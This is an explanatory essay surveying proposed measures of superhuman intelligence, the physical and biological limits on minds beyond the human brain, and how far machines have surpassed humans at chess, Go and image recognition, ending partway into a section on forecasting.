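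The paper proposes superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI) as a goal for AI. A system has SAI if it can learn to exceed humans at any task they can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. The paper would measure SAI by how quickly a system acquires new skills. This measure gives a machine credit for skills outside the human range, which a fair comparison on Chollet's terms does not.

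The definition still depends on humans, who set the pass mark for every task they can do. But the measure has no obvious ceiling, because learning times can keep getting shorter. Time is also a ratio scale, so it is meaningful to say that one system learns a task twice as fast as another.

But the result depends on which resource we count. Suppose one system learns a task in two hours on 1,000 chips, while another takes 20 hours on one chip. The first takes a tenth of the time but uses 100 times as much computation. A system that already knows the task needs no time to learn it, so the measure has to control for prior knowledge, as Chollet's does.

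Using SAI as a measure also requires deciding which tasks are useful. The paper leaves this open, mentioning economic value and social agreement as possible standards. That is reasonable in a proposal for research directions, but a measure needs agreed weights for the tasks, since a machine might learn chemistry in a minute and take a year to learn diplomacy. Without those weights, SAI gives a separate learning time for each task and no total, as critics of a single scale of intelligence would expect.

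### Optimization power

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Measuring Optimization Power* ignores learning and looks only at results. A powerful mind steers the world toward outcomes that it prefers and that would hardly ever come about by chance. The essay measures this in bits:

optimization power = −log₂(outcomes at least as good / all possible outcomes)

Suppose there are 1,024 possible outcomes and an agent achieves the one it likes best. Only one outcome in 1,024 is at least that good, and −log₂(1/1,024) = 10, so the agent has exerted 10 bits of optimisation power. The second-best outcome would be worth 9 bits, and the worst would be worth none. An agent that picked at random would average about 1.4 bits. Each extra bit means that half as many outcomes are at least as good as the one achieved.

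This measure can be calculated without reference to human performance, but it depends on the agent's goal, which we may not know. Someone who tosses a coin 30 times could claim afterwards to have wanted the exact sequence that came up, which would count as 30 bits of optimisation power. Yudkowsky answers that we should attribute a goal to a mind only if doing so helps us predict what happens next. Luck causes a similar problem, since a lottery winner achieves a very improbable outcome without skill. Averaging over repeated attempts would mostly solve this.

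The harder problem is deciding what counts as a possible outcome. Suppose the 1,024 outcomes are routes across a city, and someone adds another 1,024 that go around in circles first. The best route now scores 11 bits instead of 10, although the driver has done nothing different. If the outcomes form a continuous range, we also need a rule for how much weight each part of the range gets, and different rules give different scores.

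The choice of baseline can determine whether the human range looks narrow. With 50 symbols, there are 50^1,000 possible texts of 1,000 characters, so the best of them scores about 5,644 bits. Suppose that 2^1,000 of these texts are readable English. A writer who produces something barely readable then scores about 4,644 bits, and one whose text is among the best millionth of readable texts scores about 4,664. The two writers are almost equal when measured against random typing, but if the baseline includes only readable texts, the weaker writer scores 0 bits and the better one about 20.

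*Measuring Optimization Power* uses a similar point to explain why people underrate machines. We treat solutions that are obvious to us as the starting point, so we notice only what goes beyond them. Yudkowsky's drawing, in which the village idiot and Einstein are close together, fits a scale that starts from random noise, while Hofstadter's version fits one that starts from ordinary human competence. Both starting points are legitimate, and the formula gives no reason to choose between them.

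In a finite set of outcomes, the scale stops at the best one, which people can already reach in tic-tac-toe. Engineering and science have so many possible outcomes that the limit may be far above human performance, but to calculate a machine's score we would need to know how many designs are at least as good as the one it found. Yudkowsky accepts that we can't calculate exact figures for most real problems and regards the idea mainly as a standard for thinking about them.

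One commenter on the essay asked what distinguishes optimization power from wealth, which also lets people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with a number of bits in one field. He defines it as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which depends on both the resources used and performance across many fields. In the forum discussion *how to measure optimisation power*, a defender of the original measure argues that it already accounts for resource use, because a machine that runs out of memory before it finishes achieves nothing. This argument covers machines that fail, but two machines that reach the same outcome still get the same score, even if one uses a million times as much energy.

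*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (mattmacdermott, 2023) looks for a better formula by comparing several, with information theory as its model. Information was a vague idea too, until Claude Shannon found a way to measure it in bits for any kind of message. Optimisation might have an equally general measure, but so far bits of optimisation in one field are not clearly comparable with bits in another.

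### Tests graded by the difficulty of the task

Optimization power depends on how rare a good outcome is, which can be a poor guide to how hard that outcome is to find. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay compared a landscape with one hill to a landscape of the same size with many. The chance of landing on the highest point at random may be equally small in both. But always walking uphill leads to the highest point in the first landscape, and will probably lead to the top of a lower hill in the second.

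The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues call their field "universal psychometrics" because they want to test people, other animals and machines by the same principles. His book *The Measure of All Minds* (2017) derives a task's difficulty from the task itself, whereas psychologists usually count how many people get a question wrong. Chollet describes Hernández-Orallo's notion of difficulty as the effort necessary to construct a solution.

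One way to calculate this is to imagine a blind search through all possible programs, starting with the shortest. Suppose the simplest program that solves a task is 20 bits long and takes 1,024 steps to try out. There are about a million programs of that length, so the search takes about 2²⁰ × 2¹⁰ = 2³⁰ steps, and the difficulty is 30. In general, the difficulty is the solution's length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time, which is Levin's measure of complexity.

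Hernández-Orallo's earlier C-test applied this approach to letter series. The series *a, d, g, j* has a short rule and continues with *m*. The series *a, a, z, c, y, e, x* alternates between two sequences, one going backward through the alphabet and one going forward two letters at a time, so it continues with *g*. He could rate the second series as harder without first testing anyone.

A tester can then plot how often a system succeeds at each level of difficulty and use the area under the curve as a measure of its ability. Suppose a person solves every task up to level 30, half of those from level 31 to 34 and none above that. The person's ability is 30 + 4 × ½ = 32. A machine that solves everything up to level 60 and nothing beyond has an ability of 60. The gap of 28 levels can be expressed as search time, since a blind search would take about 268 million times as long to solve tasks 28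 levels harder. This doesn't make the machine 268 million times as intelligent, because neither it nor the person searches blindly.

Such a scale has no built-in ceiling, and testers can set tasks they could not solve themselves by starting with a solution and building the task around it. For example, anyone with a computer can multiply two 500-digit prime numbers and ask for the factors of the result. Checking the answer takes a moment, although nobody has factored a number of that size and kind. Longer primes make the task harder, so testers can extend the scale far above the human range without using human scores. This method works only for tasks whose answers someone can check, which excludes much of politics, philosophy and art.

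The levels are less certain. A tester rarely knows the shortest solution, so they can usually give only an upper limit on a task's difficulty. A new way to factor numbers would lower the level of every factoring task. The choice of reference machine also matters, but less than in universal intelligence, because an extra five bits moves a task up only five levels. A difference of 100 bits would be far larger than the gap between the person and the machine in the example, but would hardly matter at levels in the thousands.

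Testers also have to decide which tasks to include at each level. A machine might solve every factoring task at level 60 but fail half the language tasks at level 30. An average would hide this difference, but separate curves for different abilities, like ADeLe's separate dimensions, would show it.

### Intelligence without a fixed goal

All of these measures need a goal or a standard of success. David Weinbaum (Weaver) and Viktoras Veitas, whose work Goertzel draws on in his review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, question that assumption. Their idea of "open-ended intelligence" treats intelligence as a process in which a system organizes itself, forms its own goals and may later replace them. A growing child fits this idea better than a chess program does, because growing up changes what a person wants as well as what they can do.

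This is a useful warning for anyone who judges a very advanced machine by how well it pursues its original goals. But Weaver and Veitas offer no way to calculate a score, and it is hard to see how they could. If a system keeps changing its goals, a tester cannot easily tell whether it has become better at reaching them or has switched to easier ones.

### How the measures would rate a machine far beyond humans

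In the table, "far beyond humans" means a machine that outperforms the best people by a wide margin at most tasks they care about.

| Measure | Role of humans | Upper limit | Result for a machine far beyond humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | None in the formula, but somebody has to choose the reference machine | AIXI's score | A higher score than people's on a suitable reference machine, perhaps only slightly |
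| Chollet's learning efficiency | They supply the range of tasks and the assumed prior knowledge | Probably perfect use of information | A higher score if it learns from less, but no credit for skills people cannot learn |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Ordinary players' action counts are the baseline | 100% | At most 100%, the same as a machine that only matches the baseline |
| Superhuman adaptable intelligence | They set the pass mark for tasks they can do | None, though learning times cannot fall below zero | Shorter learning times on many tasks, with no agreed total |
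| Optimization power | None, once somebody has fixed the goal and the possible outcomes | The best possible outcome | More bits wherever better outcomes exist, but exact figures only in simple cases |
| Tests graded by difficulty | None in the units, but people choose the tasks | None, as long as testers can set harder tasks and check the answers | Success at levels where every person fails |
| Open-ended intelligence | None | None | No score |

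## How much room physics and biology leave above the human brain

A measure can have a top score that no physical machine could approach, as AIXI shows. How far real minds could exceed human ones depends on what limits the brain and whether those limits would also apply to a machine.

### The brain's hardware

A human brain takes up about 1,400 cubic centimeters and runs on roughly 20 watts, about as much as a dim light bulb. It has about 86 billion neurons and, according to Scientific American's *The brain, solved*, about 100 trillion connections between them, called synapses. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) questioned whether anyone knows the number of neurons, and *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (Lent, 2025) defended the figure. The rest of this section does not depend on the exact number.

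A neuron can fire up to about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at about two billion cycles a second. According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom says digital components are ten million times faster than neurons and communicate about two million times faster. *Evolution of the human brain* (Hofman, 2014) reports that even the fastest nerve fibers need 1 to 5 milliseconds to carry a signal across the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Light travels roughly the same distance, 15 centimeters, in half a nanosecond.

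### Why a speed ratio is not an intelligence ratio

A laptop's parts run about ten million times as fast as the brain's, but intelligence does not rise in proportion to the speed of the parts. The brain makes up for its slow parts by using a huge number of them at once. If 100 trillion synapses each carry 100 signals a second, the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second. Yudkowsky (2013) uses this figure in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and calls it crude. A single processor core that did one operation per cycle would need about 58 days to do one second of that work.

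The processor's advantage is greatest in long chains of steps where each step needs the result of the one before. Neurons that fire 100 times a second can complete at most about 100 such steps a second, while the processor can complete two billion. This speed helps far more with long division than with recognizing a face, which the brain does in a few steps with a great many neurons working at once.

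The total number of operations is also a poor guide to ability. Yudkowsky's example is the chess program Deep Rybka 3, which played far better than the world champion Garry Kasparov on 2.8 billion operations a second, less than a three-millionth of the crude figure for Kasparov's brain. The brain had not evolved to play chess and could apply only a little of its computing power to the game. Yudkowsky therefore expects better algorithms to matter more than faster hardware.

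### A scaled-up primate brain

The human brain is about as large as a primate brain with 86 billion neurons should be, although neuroscientists used to regard it as an exception among mammals. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel tested this by breaking brain tissue down into a liquid suspension of cell nuclei and counting them. Her chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) reports that a rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as large, but a primate brain with ten times as many is only 10 or 11 times as large. Primates can therefore pack far more neurons into a brain of a given size, and the human brain has more neurons than any other primate brain.

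Having more neurons in total is not enough for greater intelligence. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human number. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, which may reflect the elephant's specialized senses and movements. The rest of the brain had about 6 billion, whereas the human cortex alone has about 17 billion.

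If the number of cortical neurons largely determines intelligence, a primate with twice as many as a human should be smarter than a human. However, nobody has shown that the number of neurons matters this much. Yudkowsky thinks humans are smarter than chimpanzees mostly because human brains use better algorithms. He argues that evolution can change the size of an organ quickly, so it would have produced humans much sooner if a larger brain had been enough.

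Growing a larger brain seems to have been fairly easy. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* attributes the human brain's size mainly to a few changes in gene regulation, which extended the rapid growth of the fetal brain into infancy. Something must have kept brains from growing further. Two candidates are a shortage of food and the difficulty of giving birth to a baby with a large head, neither of which would affect a machine. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that a shortage of energy limits brain size in the great apes and that human ancestors found a way around it. Hofman doubts that the difficulty of birth sets the limit, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours.

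### The wiring limit

A third candidate is wiring. If every unit in a network has its own line to every other, *U* units need *U*(*U* − 1) lines. A thousand units need 999,000 lines, and two thousand need almost four million. Brains avoid most of this wiring by connecting neurons mainly to their neighbors, but long-distance wiring still takes up a larger share of the brain as brains grow. It fills 9% of a pygmy marmoset's brain and about 35% of a human's, and Hofman's model predicts about half for a primate brain of 3,000 cubic centimeters. The wires also get longer, so signals take longer to arrive.

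Hofman concludes that a brain's processing power would peak at about 3,500 cubic centimeters, two to three times the present size of the human brain, and that a brain larger than that would work less efficiently. He also cites a 1995 model by Peter Cochrane and colleagues, in which the human brain processes 20–30% less information than the best possible brain of its type. On that model, the best brain would process only 1.25 to 1.43 times as much as ours.

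These results put humans close to the limit, but only for brains that keep the same layout and the same kind of neuron. They also concern how much information a brain processes, which may be only weakly related to how well it thinks. According to Yudkowsky, the correlation between brain size and IQ is only about 0.3. The mathematician John von Neumann, whom he and many others consider the smartest person who ever lived, did not have a noticeably enormous head.

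Wiring delays also limit a machine's size much less than a brain's. In the 1 to 5 milliseconds that a nerve signal takes to cross the cortex, light travels 300 to 1,500 kilometers. A computer the size of a country could therefore send a signal from end to end about as quickly as a brain does.

### What human evolution suggests about returns

Yudkowsky argues from human evolution against sharply diminishing returns, in which each further gain in intelligence would be many times harder than the last. The step from *Australopithecus*, an early relative with a brain about the size of a chimpanzee's, to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, and the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans took about 1.8 million. If the later step had been ten times as hard, we would expect it to have taken longer.

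He acknowledges the objection that nobody knows whether the two steps were equal gains in intelligence, but argues that brain sizes, tools and campfires all suggest steady or slightly accelerating progress. This is a judgment based on a few fossils and artifacts, because the intelligence of *Homo erectus* can't be tested directly.

His argument from energy is stronger. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same thinking with less energy, and extra thinking brought little benefit, our ancestors' brains should have shrunk to save energy. Instead they grew, so the benefit of extra thinking must have continued to outweigh the energy it used.

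Yudkowsky uses a standard result from genetics to show that natural selection had little room to make up for falling returns by favoring intelligence more and more strongly. A mutation that raises an individual's expected number of offspring by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading to everyone, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so in a population of *N*. With an advantage of 3% and a population of 500,000, the chance is 6% and the time is 875 generations. With an advantage of 0.3%, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to 8,750 generations, or over 200,000 years. Evolution would therefore have slowed drastically if each improvement had become worth that much less.

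However, the formula measures success in leaving descendants, which doesn't always match intelligence. Yudkowsky accepts that if people prefer the cleverest available mate, a slight advantage in intelligence could bring a large advantage in offspring. Much of the human lead over chimpanzees may also come from language, which lets each generation build on the last. A species can gain the ability to accumulate knowledge only once, so a smarter machine might not get a comparable boost. Yudkowsky replies that people may have gained this ability only partly, since they still can't copy a skill directly from one brain to another.

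The fossil record also covers intelligence only up to the human level. It is fairly good evidence that intelligence did not become drastically harder to improve up to that point, but using it to predict what happens beyond assumes that the trend continues. Yudkowsky sees no reason why the difficulty should rise sharply just past humans. This is a version of the coincidence argument, and neither shows how far above humans the limit is.

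### Hsu's estimate from human genes

In *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014), the physicist Stephen Hsu argues that combining genetic variants people already carry could produce someone as far beyond von Neumann in intelligence as von Neumann was beyond an ordinary person.

Suppose 10,000 variants affect cognitive ability and each favorable one adds the same small amount. The number of favorable variants would then vary by chance from person to person, with a standard deviation of roughly √10,000, or 100. Hsu guesses that von Neumann was six standard deviations above average, which would mean about 600 extra favorable variants. A person with nearly all 10,000 would be about 100 standard deviations above average. Such a person is so unlikely to be born through ordinary reproduction that we should not expect ever to have seen one.

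This calculation ignores how common each variant is. In an example elsewhere in the paper, Hsu gives each unfavorable variant a frequency of 10%. An average person then has 1,000 of them, and the standard deviation is about √1,000, or 32. Removing all 1,000 would raise ability by about 32 standard deviations instead of 100. That is still more than five times von Neumann's lead and would correspond to an IQ of about 580. We can't tell from that number, or from Bostrom's 6,455, what the person could do.

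The number of genetic variants is also uncertain. Hsu treats 10,000 as a rough upper bound. He looked for a signal of about 40 genetic differences per standard deviation of ability, but the random noise in his data was somewhat larger.

Hsu's best evidence comes from breeding. After more than 100 generations, maize selected for high oil content differed from maize selected for low oil content by 32 times the original standard deviation. Wild chickens lay about one egg a month, while farm chickens lay almost one a day. Chickens also show how such progress can stop, because a hen needs about a day to form an egg. Brains may have a similar limit, and Hofman's work suggests that wiring could cause it. Hsu's estimate requires thousands of small improvements to keep adding up far outside the range observed in people. That is more plausible if most of them improve learning or reduce mistakes than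 if they enlarge the brain.

Even the full 100 standard deviations would be what a human brain could achieve with existing genetic variants, so if Hsu is right, other kinds of mind could presumably go further.

### The limits set by physics

Genewein and colleagues list several physical limits that would apply to any superintelligence. The table compares four of them with the brain.

| Limit | What it restricts | Human brain | Physical maximum |
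|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of light | How fast signals travel | About 150 meters a second | 300 million meters a second |
| Landauer's principle | Operations per joule of energy | About 5 × 10¹⁴ | About 3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Bremermann's limit | Operations a second in 1.5 kg of matter | About 10¹⁶ | About 2 × 10⁵⁰ |
| Bekenstein bound | Bits stored in the brain's mass and volume | About 10¹³ | About 3 × 10⁴² |

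Engineering problems would almost certainly stop a designer long before Bremermann's limit or the Bekenstein bound did. Landauer's principle is more informative. It sets the minimum heat released by erasing one bit of information at *kT* ln 2, where *T* is the temperature in kelvins and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough for at most about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures.

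Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that a simple arithmetic operation erases about 10 bits, because it takes in two 8-bit numbers, returns one and needs a little intermediate work. That allows 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. A computer running on the brain's 20 watts could then perform 6 × 10²⁰ operations a second, or 60,000 times the crude estimate for the brain. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁸ operations a second, a hundred times the estimate, the computer would still perform 600 times as many.

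Forethought estimates that current chips perform about 10¹³ operations per joule, so the brain is still about 50 times as efficient on these figures. But a machine can use far more power than the brain's 20 watts. A data center using a gigawatt could perform 10²² operations a second with current chips, the same number as a million brains. Landauer's principle limits efficiency only for operations that erase information, so reversible computers, which avoid erasing it, could in theory exceed that limit.

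The speed of light matters sooner than the other physical limits. A participant in the forum discussion *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth* points out that messages already travel around the Earth at about that speed, so communication can't get much faster. A signal needs about 67 milliseconds to reach the other side of the planet along the surface, and almost half a second to cross a computer the size of Jupiter. Parts of such a machine could think very quickly, but the whole machine would take longer than a human brain to combine information from all its parts.

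### From more computation to more intelligence

Forethought also estimates how far "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as extra computing power, could grow before reaching physical limits. It expects about 12 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) from better software and 6 from better chips. Building more chips could add another 5 using energy captured on Earth. AI chips used only 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity, and solar power could supply far more than people now use. The total is 23 orders of magnitude, or 32 if solar collectors in space captured all of the Sun's output.

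Forethought calls this a rough research note, and its least certain figure is the one for software, which makes up over half of the smaller total. Forethought guesses that training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would take 10²⁹ operations. It puts a human lifetime of learning at 10²⁴, so matching human efficiency would save 5 orders of magnitude. It adds 4 to 10 more because people spend little of their lives studying and evolution probably did not find the best learning algorithm. This gives a range of 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with 12 in the middle. The estimate also assumes that an operation in a computer is about as useful as one in a brain.

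Even a reliable total would only measure computation, and we don't know how much intelligence a given amount of computation produces. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much compute as the last, 23 orders of magnitude allow 23 steps, but if each takes a thousand times as much, they allow fewer than eight. Genewein and colleagues think ability could grow in line with effective compute, only with its logarithm, or somewhere in between.

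Human evolution gives some reason for optimism about converting more hardware into more intelligence. Our brains are only three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's, so the gain in intelligence did not require a hundred times the hardware. But 23 orders of magnitude, or about 38 fourfold increases, should not be expected to bring 38 leaps of the same size, because changes in how the brain works probably produced much of the gain. Nobody knows how many more such improvements are possible.

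### Limits that computing power hardly moves

Other limits on Genewein and colleagues' list could keep a superintelligence much closer to what people can already do. One comes from complexity theory, which studies how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. If a planner has to check every combination of *n* projects to find the best one, there are 2*ⁿ* combinations to check. If today's computers can handle 60 projects, computers 10²³ times as powerful could handle 136, and using all the Sun's energy would raise the number to only 166.

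As in chess, finding a very good answer may take far less computation than finding the perfect one. Experts can also be wrong about how much computation a problem needs. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that certain problems always require exponentially more computation as they get larger. If one of these refutations is correct, those problems are easier than most experts believed.

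Logic sets limits that no amount of computing power can overcome. For example, no general method can tell which programs run forever. A superintelligence could give the right answer for many programs that baffle human experts, but not for every program.

Chaos sets a more practical limit on prediction. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small measurement errors grow until they ruin the forecast. If errors double every two days, measuring everything a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 20 days, because 1,000 is roughly ten doublings. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* says that AI will quite soon reach limits that include the predictability of the world. This seems right for the weather a month ahead, and perhaps for some political and economic events. But it is little guide to fields such as chemistry or mathematics, where small errors need not grow this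 way.

Experiments also take time. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes five years, however intelligent the researchers are, unless they can find an earlier sign of success or simulate the body accurately enough. Yudkowsky suggests looking at whether a field's equipment sits idle to see where this limit already applies. Astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute on their telescopes and accelerators, so thinking faster would mostly leave them waiting. Most other laboratories close at night, which suggests that their progress depends more on the researchers' time than on the equipment.

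He also argues that people learn far too little from the data they already have. In 2013 he suggested that a machine might work out the shapes of proteins by thought alone. DeepMind's AlphaFold later learned to predict most of them, using structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. A smarter mind can therefore skip some experiments, but often only because people have already done others. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* calls it plausible that automated research would produce AI far better than today's human experts, but questions whether a shortage of capable workers is the main thing holding technology back.

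## How far machines have passed humans, task by task

Physics allows minds far better than ours, but its limits are too remote to show how much better anyone could do at a particular task. Machines have already passed the best people at several tasks, and their progress since then is more direct evidence. Chess is a good place to start because one rating system covers beginners, champions and programs.

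### The distance in chess

Chess players compare their strength with Elo ratings. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

In the Elo system, a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent has an expected score of 10/11, or about 0.91. The expected score depends only on the difference between the two ratings, so Elo ratings form an interval scale, and we can compare the gap between two players with the gap between two others.

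AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts human ratings between about 800, for a beginner, and 2,882, the record Magnus Carlsen set in 2014. That range is about 2,082 points wide. In May 2026, CCRL (2026), a group that tests chess programs against each other, ranked Stockfish 17.1 first on its list for fast games, with a rating of 3,792. That is 910 points above Carlsen's record, a gap equal to about 44% of the human range.

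| Pairing | Rating gap | Points the weaker player should win in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsen at his best and a professional (2,200) | 682 | 19 |
| Stockfish and Carlsen at his best | 910 | 5 |
| Carlsen at his best and an average player (1,500) | 1,382 | 0.35 |
| Carlsen at his best and a beginner (800) | 2,082 | 0.006 |

The chess program Stockfish has an expected score of about 99.5% against Carlsen, so he would draw about one game in 95. The gap between Stockfish and Carlsen is larger than the gap between Carlsen and an ordinary professional, but much smaller than the gap between Carlsen and an average player.

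The 910 points are approximate, because ratings are reliable when players meet each other or share opponents, and the strongest programs now play almost entirely against other programs. Ratings also vary between lists. Banks gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4,103 at Fischer Random, a variant with a shuffled starting position, in *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (28th February)*, but 3,827 at another variant in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (25th July)*. That 276-point gap is a reason not to take the 44% too literally.

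### Draws, handicaps and a solved game

Elo ratings also compress the gaps between the strongest players, because strong programs draw so often. Schröder's *Diary STC rating list* reports 27,000 games between a January 2026 version of Stockfish and other programs. Stockfish won 8,937, lost 1,358 and drew 16,705. Its score of 64% corresponds to a lead of about 100 points. If draws were excluded, the lead would be about 327 points.

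Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides in chess leads to a draw, though nobody has proved it. If a perfect player met a program that made a losing mistake in two games out of 100 and drew the rest, the perfect player would score 51%, a rating lead of only 7 points. Ratings could therefore stop rising while programs were still making mistakes, because other programs were seldom good enough to exploit them.

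In draughts (checkers), we know the best possible result. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) that perfect play leads to a draw, although the game has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. Marion Tinsley, the best human player, lost only a handful of games in more than 40 years. When he played Schaeffer's program Chinook in 1992, he won four games, lost two and drew 33. People had come very close to perfect results, though they could calculate only a tiny part of the game, so even an enormously complicated game can leave almost no room for improvement.

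Handicaps get around the problem of draws in chess. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes about AI, uses them in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* to estimate how far people are from perfect play. When programs first overtook the best humans, removing one of the program's pawns put the human ahead again. Programs can now give up the equivalent of about 2.4 pawns. Alexander, who says he knows nothing about chess, roughly estimates that a three-pawn handicap is about three times the difference between the world champion and an average grandmaster. The third pawn is taking somewhat longer than the first two, which might be the start of a plateau, but he thinks it is too early to tell.

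### How long machines took to cross the human range

According to AI Impacts, the first complete chess program appeared in 1957 and played at about the level of a human beginner. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997, but no program had a higher rating than every human until 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2,902, compared with Kasparov's 2,851. Chess programs took about 49 years to cross the human range.

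Programs gained about 43 points a year on the way to the human record. The best program then rose to 3,558 by July 2020, gaining about 47 points a year over the next 14 years. The starting figure of 800 comes from a diagram that gives no source, so the first rate could easily be wrong by a few points. Still, progress did not noticeably slow near the human record. We would expect it to have slowed there if the best people had been close to a natural limit.

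*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) finds that programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner level to beating the best human players. They were better than human beginners by 1987, and in May 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. By October, a new version was winning 89 games out of 100 against the one that beat Ke. Under the Elo formula, that is a gain of about 363 points in five months, though games between two related programs may exaggerate how much stronger the new one would be against other opponents.

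Progress was much faster in image recognition. ImageNet is a collection of labeled photographs, and an answer counts as correct if the right label is among five guesses. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five untrained people tried the task, and their median error rate was 19%. The better of two people who had studied the categories had an error rate of 5.1%. The best program in the annual contest beat the untrained median in 2012, with an error rate of 15.3%, and another program beat the better trained person in 2015, with 4.5%. That took only three years, but a handful of friends and two trained volunteers are a poor sample of humanity, and nobody knows how well a talented person with years of practice would do.

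The fifty-year history of computer chess is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's drawing, which puts the village idiot and Einstein almost next to each other. Alexander considers several explanations in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017). One, from Katja Grace, is that everybody carries harmful mutations. Breaking a random part of a machine makes it worse, but this doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or would be easy to improve. People could therefore differ a lot in ability even if their brains all have the same design.

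Another explanation is that brains are not built for chess. Alexander imagines a girl whose powerful gaming computer only runs Minecraft, so she has to do her homework on a calculator built from blocks in the game. The calculator is very slow even though the computer is very fast. Bad chess players may be using their brains in a similarly indirect way, while good ones may have found a way to use more of the hardware. Alexander sees driving as a problem for this explanation. It relies on vision and movement, which brains are built for, yet in 2017 self-driving cars also seemed stuck between the worst and best human drivers.

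He also considers that a program may be superhuman at some parts of a task and subhuman at others, so its average stays in the human range for a long time. This surely happens, but he finds it surprising that the average would land there so often.

Alexander's last explanation is that Yudkowsky's drawing is wrong and people really do differ widely in intelligence. He illustrates this with made-up scores on a scale for all animals: 10 for a mouse, 20 for a chimpanzee, 50 for the village idiot, 100 for an average person and 200 for Einstein. Most of the distance from mouse to Einstein would then lie within the human range. As weak evidence, he mentions a sample of 46 men whose brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimeters, though brain size predicts intelligence poorly in people. That range is nearly as large as the gap between the smallest of those brains and the largest chimpanzee brains,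 which are about 500 cubic centimeters.

### What Yudkowsky took back

In 2025, someone wrote on social media that the biggest lesson of the last few years was that Yudkowsky's drawing was completely wrong to show a tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". But he pointed out that AI had so far spent less than 7% of its 75-year history (about five years) in that gap, and that models had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, both from 2024.

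Other people then argued about what he had conceded. He explained that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein", and that he had not been talking about how vast the space above Einstein is.

Some participants defended the drawing by blaming the slow crossing on how companies train language models. The models learn from human text, so they quickly reach the level of ordinary writing, but there is much less text that could teach them to think like a genius. Others thought the models make up for mediocre reasoning with immense knowledge. If either explanation is right, the slow crossing reflects current models more than the distance between human minds. Some remembered Yudkowsky and others predicting a transition over weeks or months, and thought five years already proved that prediction wrong.

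Machines have since improved quickly at mathematics. In September 2024, o1 may have been at the village idiot's level. About 26 months later, Claude found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with a mathematician guiding it. Other abilities, such as judgment, have not improved as quickly.

The time machines took to cross the human range in different tasks is evidence about whether they cross it quickly. Chess and Go count against that claim, while ImageNet and perhaps mathematics count in its favor. These times are weaker evidence about how wide the range is, and almost no evidence about how far machines can go beyond it. Chess programs took half a century to cross the human range and then improved by hundreds more rating points. On ImageNet, the crossing took three years, but a trained person's error rate was already 5.1%, so there was little left to gain.

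### The case for little headroom

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that machines have little room to outperform the best people at most important tasks. They compare AI to electricity and object to treating it like a separate species (Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes their prediction. They accept that AI can go far beyond people in chess, where speed matters a great deal, but they expect relatively few real tasks to be like that. They think many others have a high "irreducible error", meaning mistakes nobody can avoid because the outcome is partly random, and that "human performance is essentially near that limit". For example, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly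 if those people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

In an interview for the digital rights group EFF, Narayanan gives two reasons for expecting this in most jobs. The first is that the knowledge needed to do better is often missing. Doctors, for example, fail because medical research has discovered only so much about the body, not because they think too slowly. The second is that people may already perform about as well as possible. In the case of persuasion, he doesn't believe any piece of text could convince you of something you never wanted to believe.

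This argument is useful because it makes predictions. It also applies to each task separately, so it does not depend on whether intelligence can be put on a single scale.

### Forecasting

A common way to grade a forecast is the Brier score, (*q* − *x*)², where *q* is the forecast probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the true chance is *p*, the average score is:

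*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

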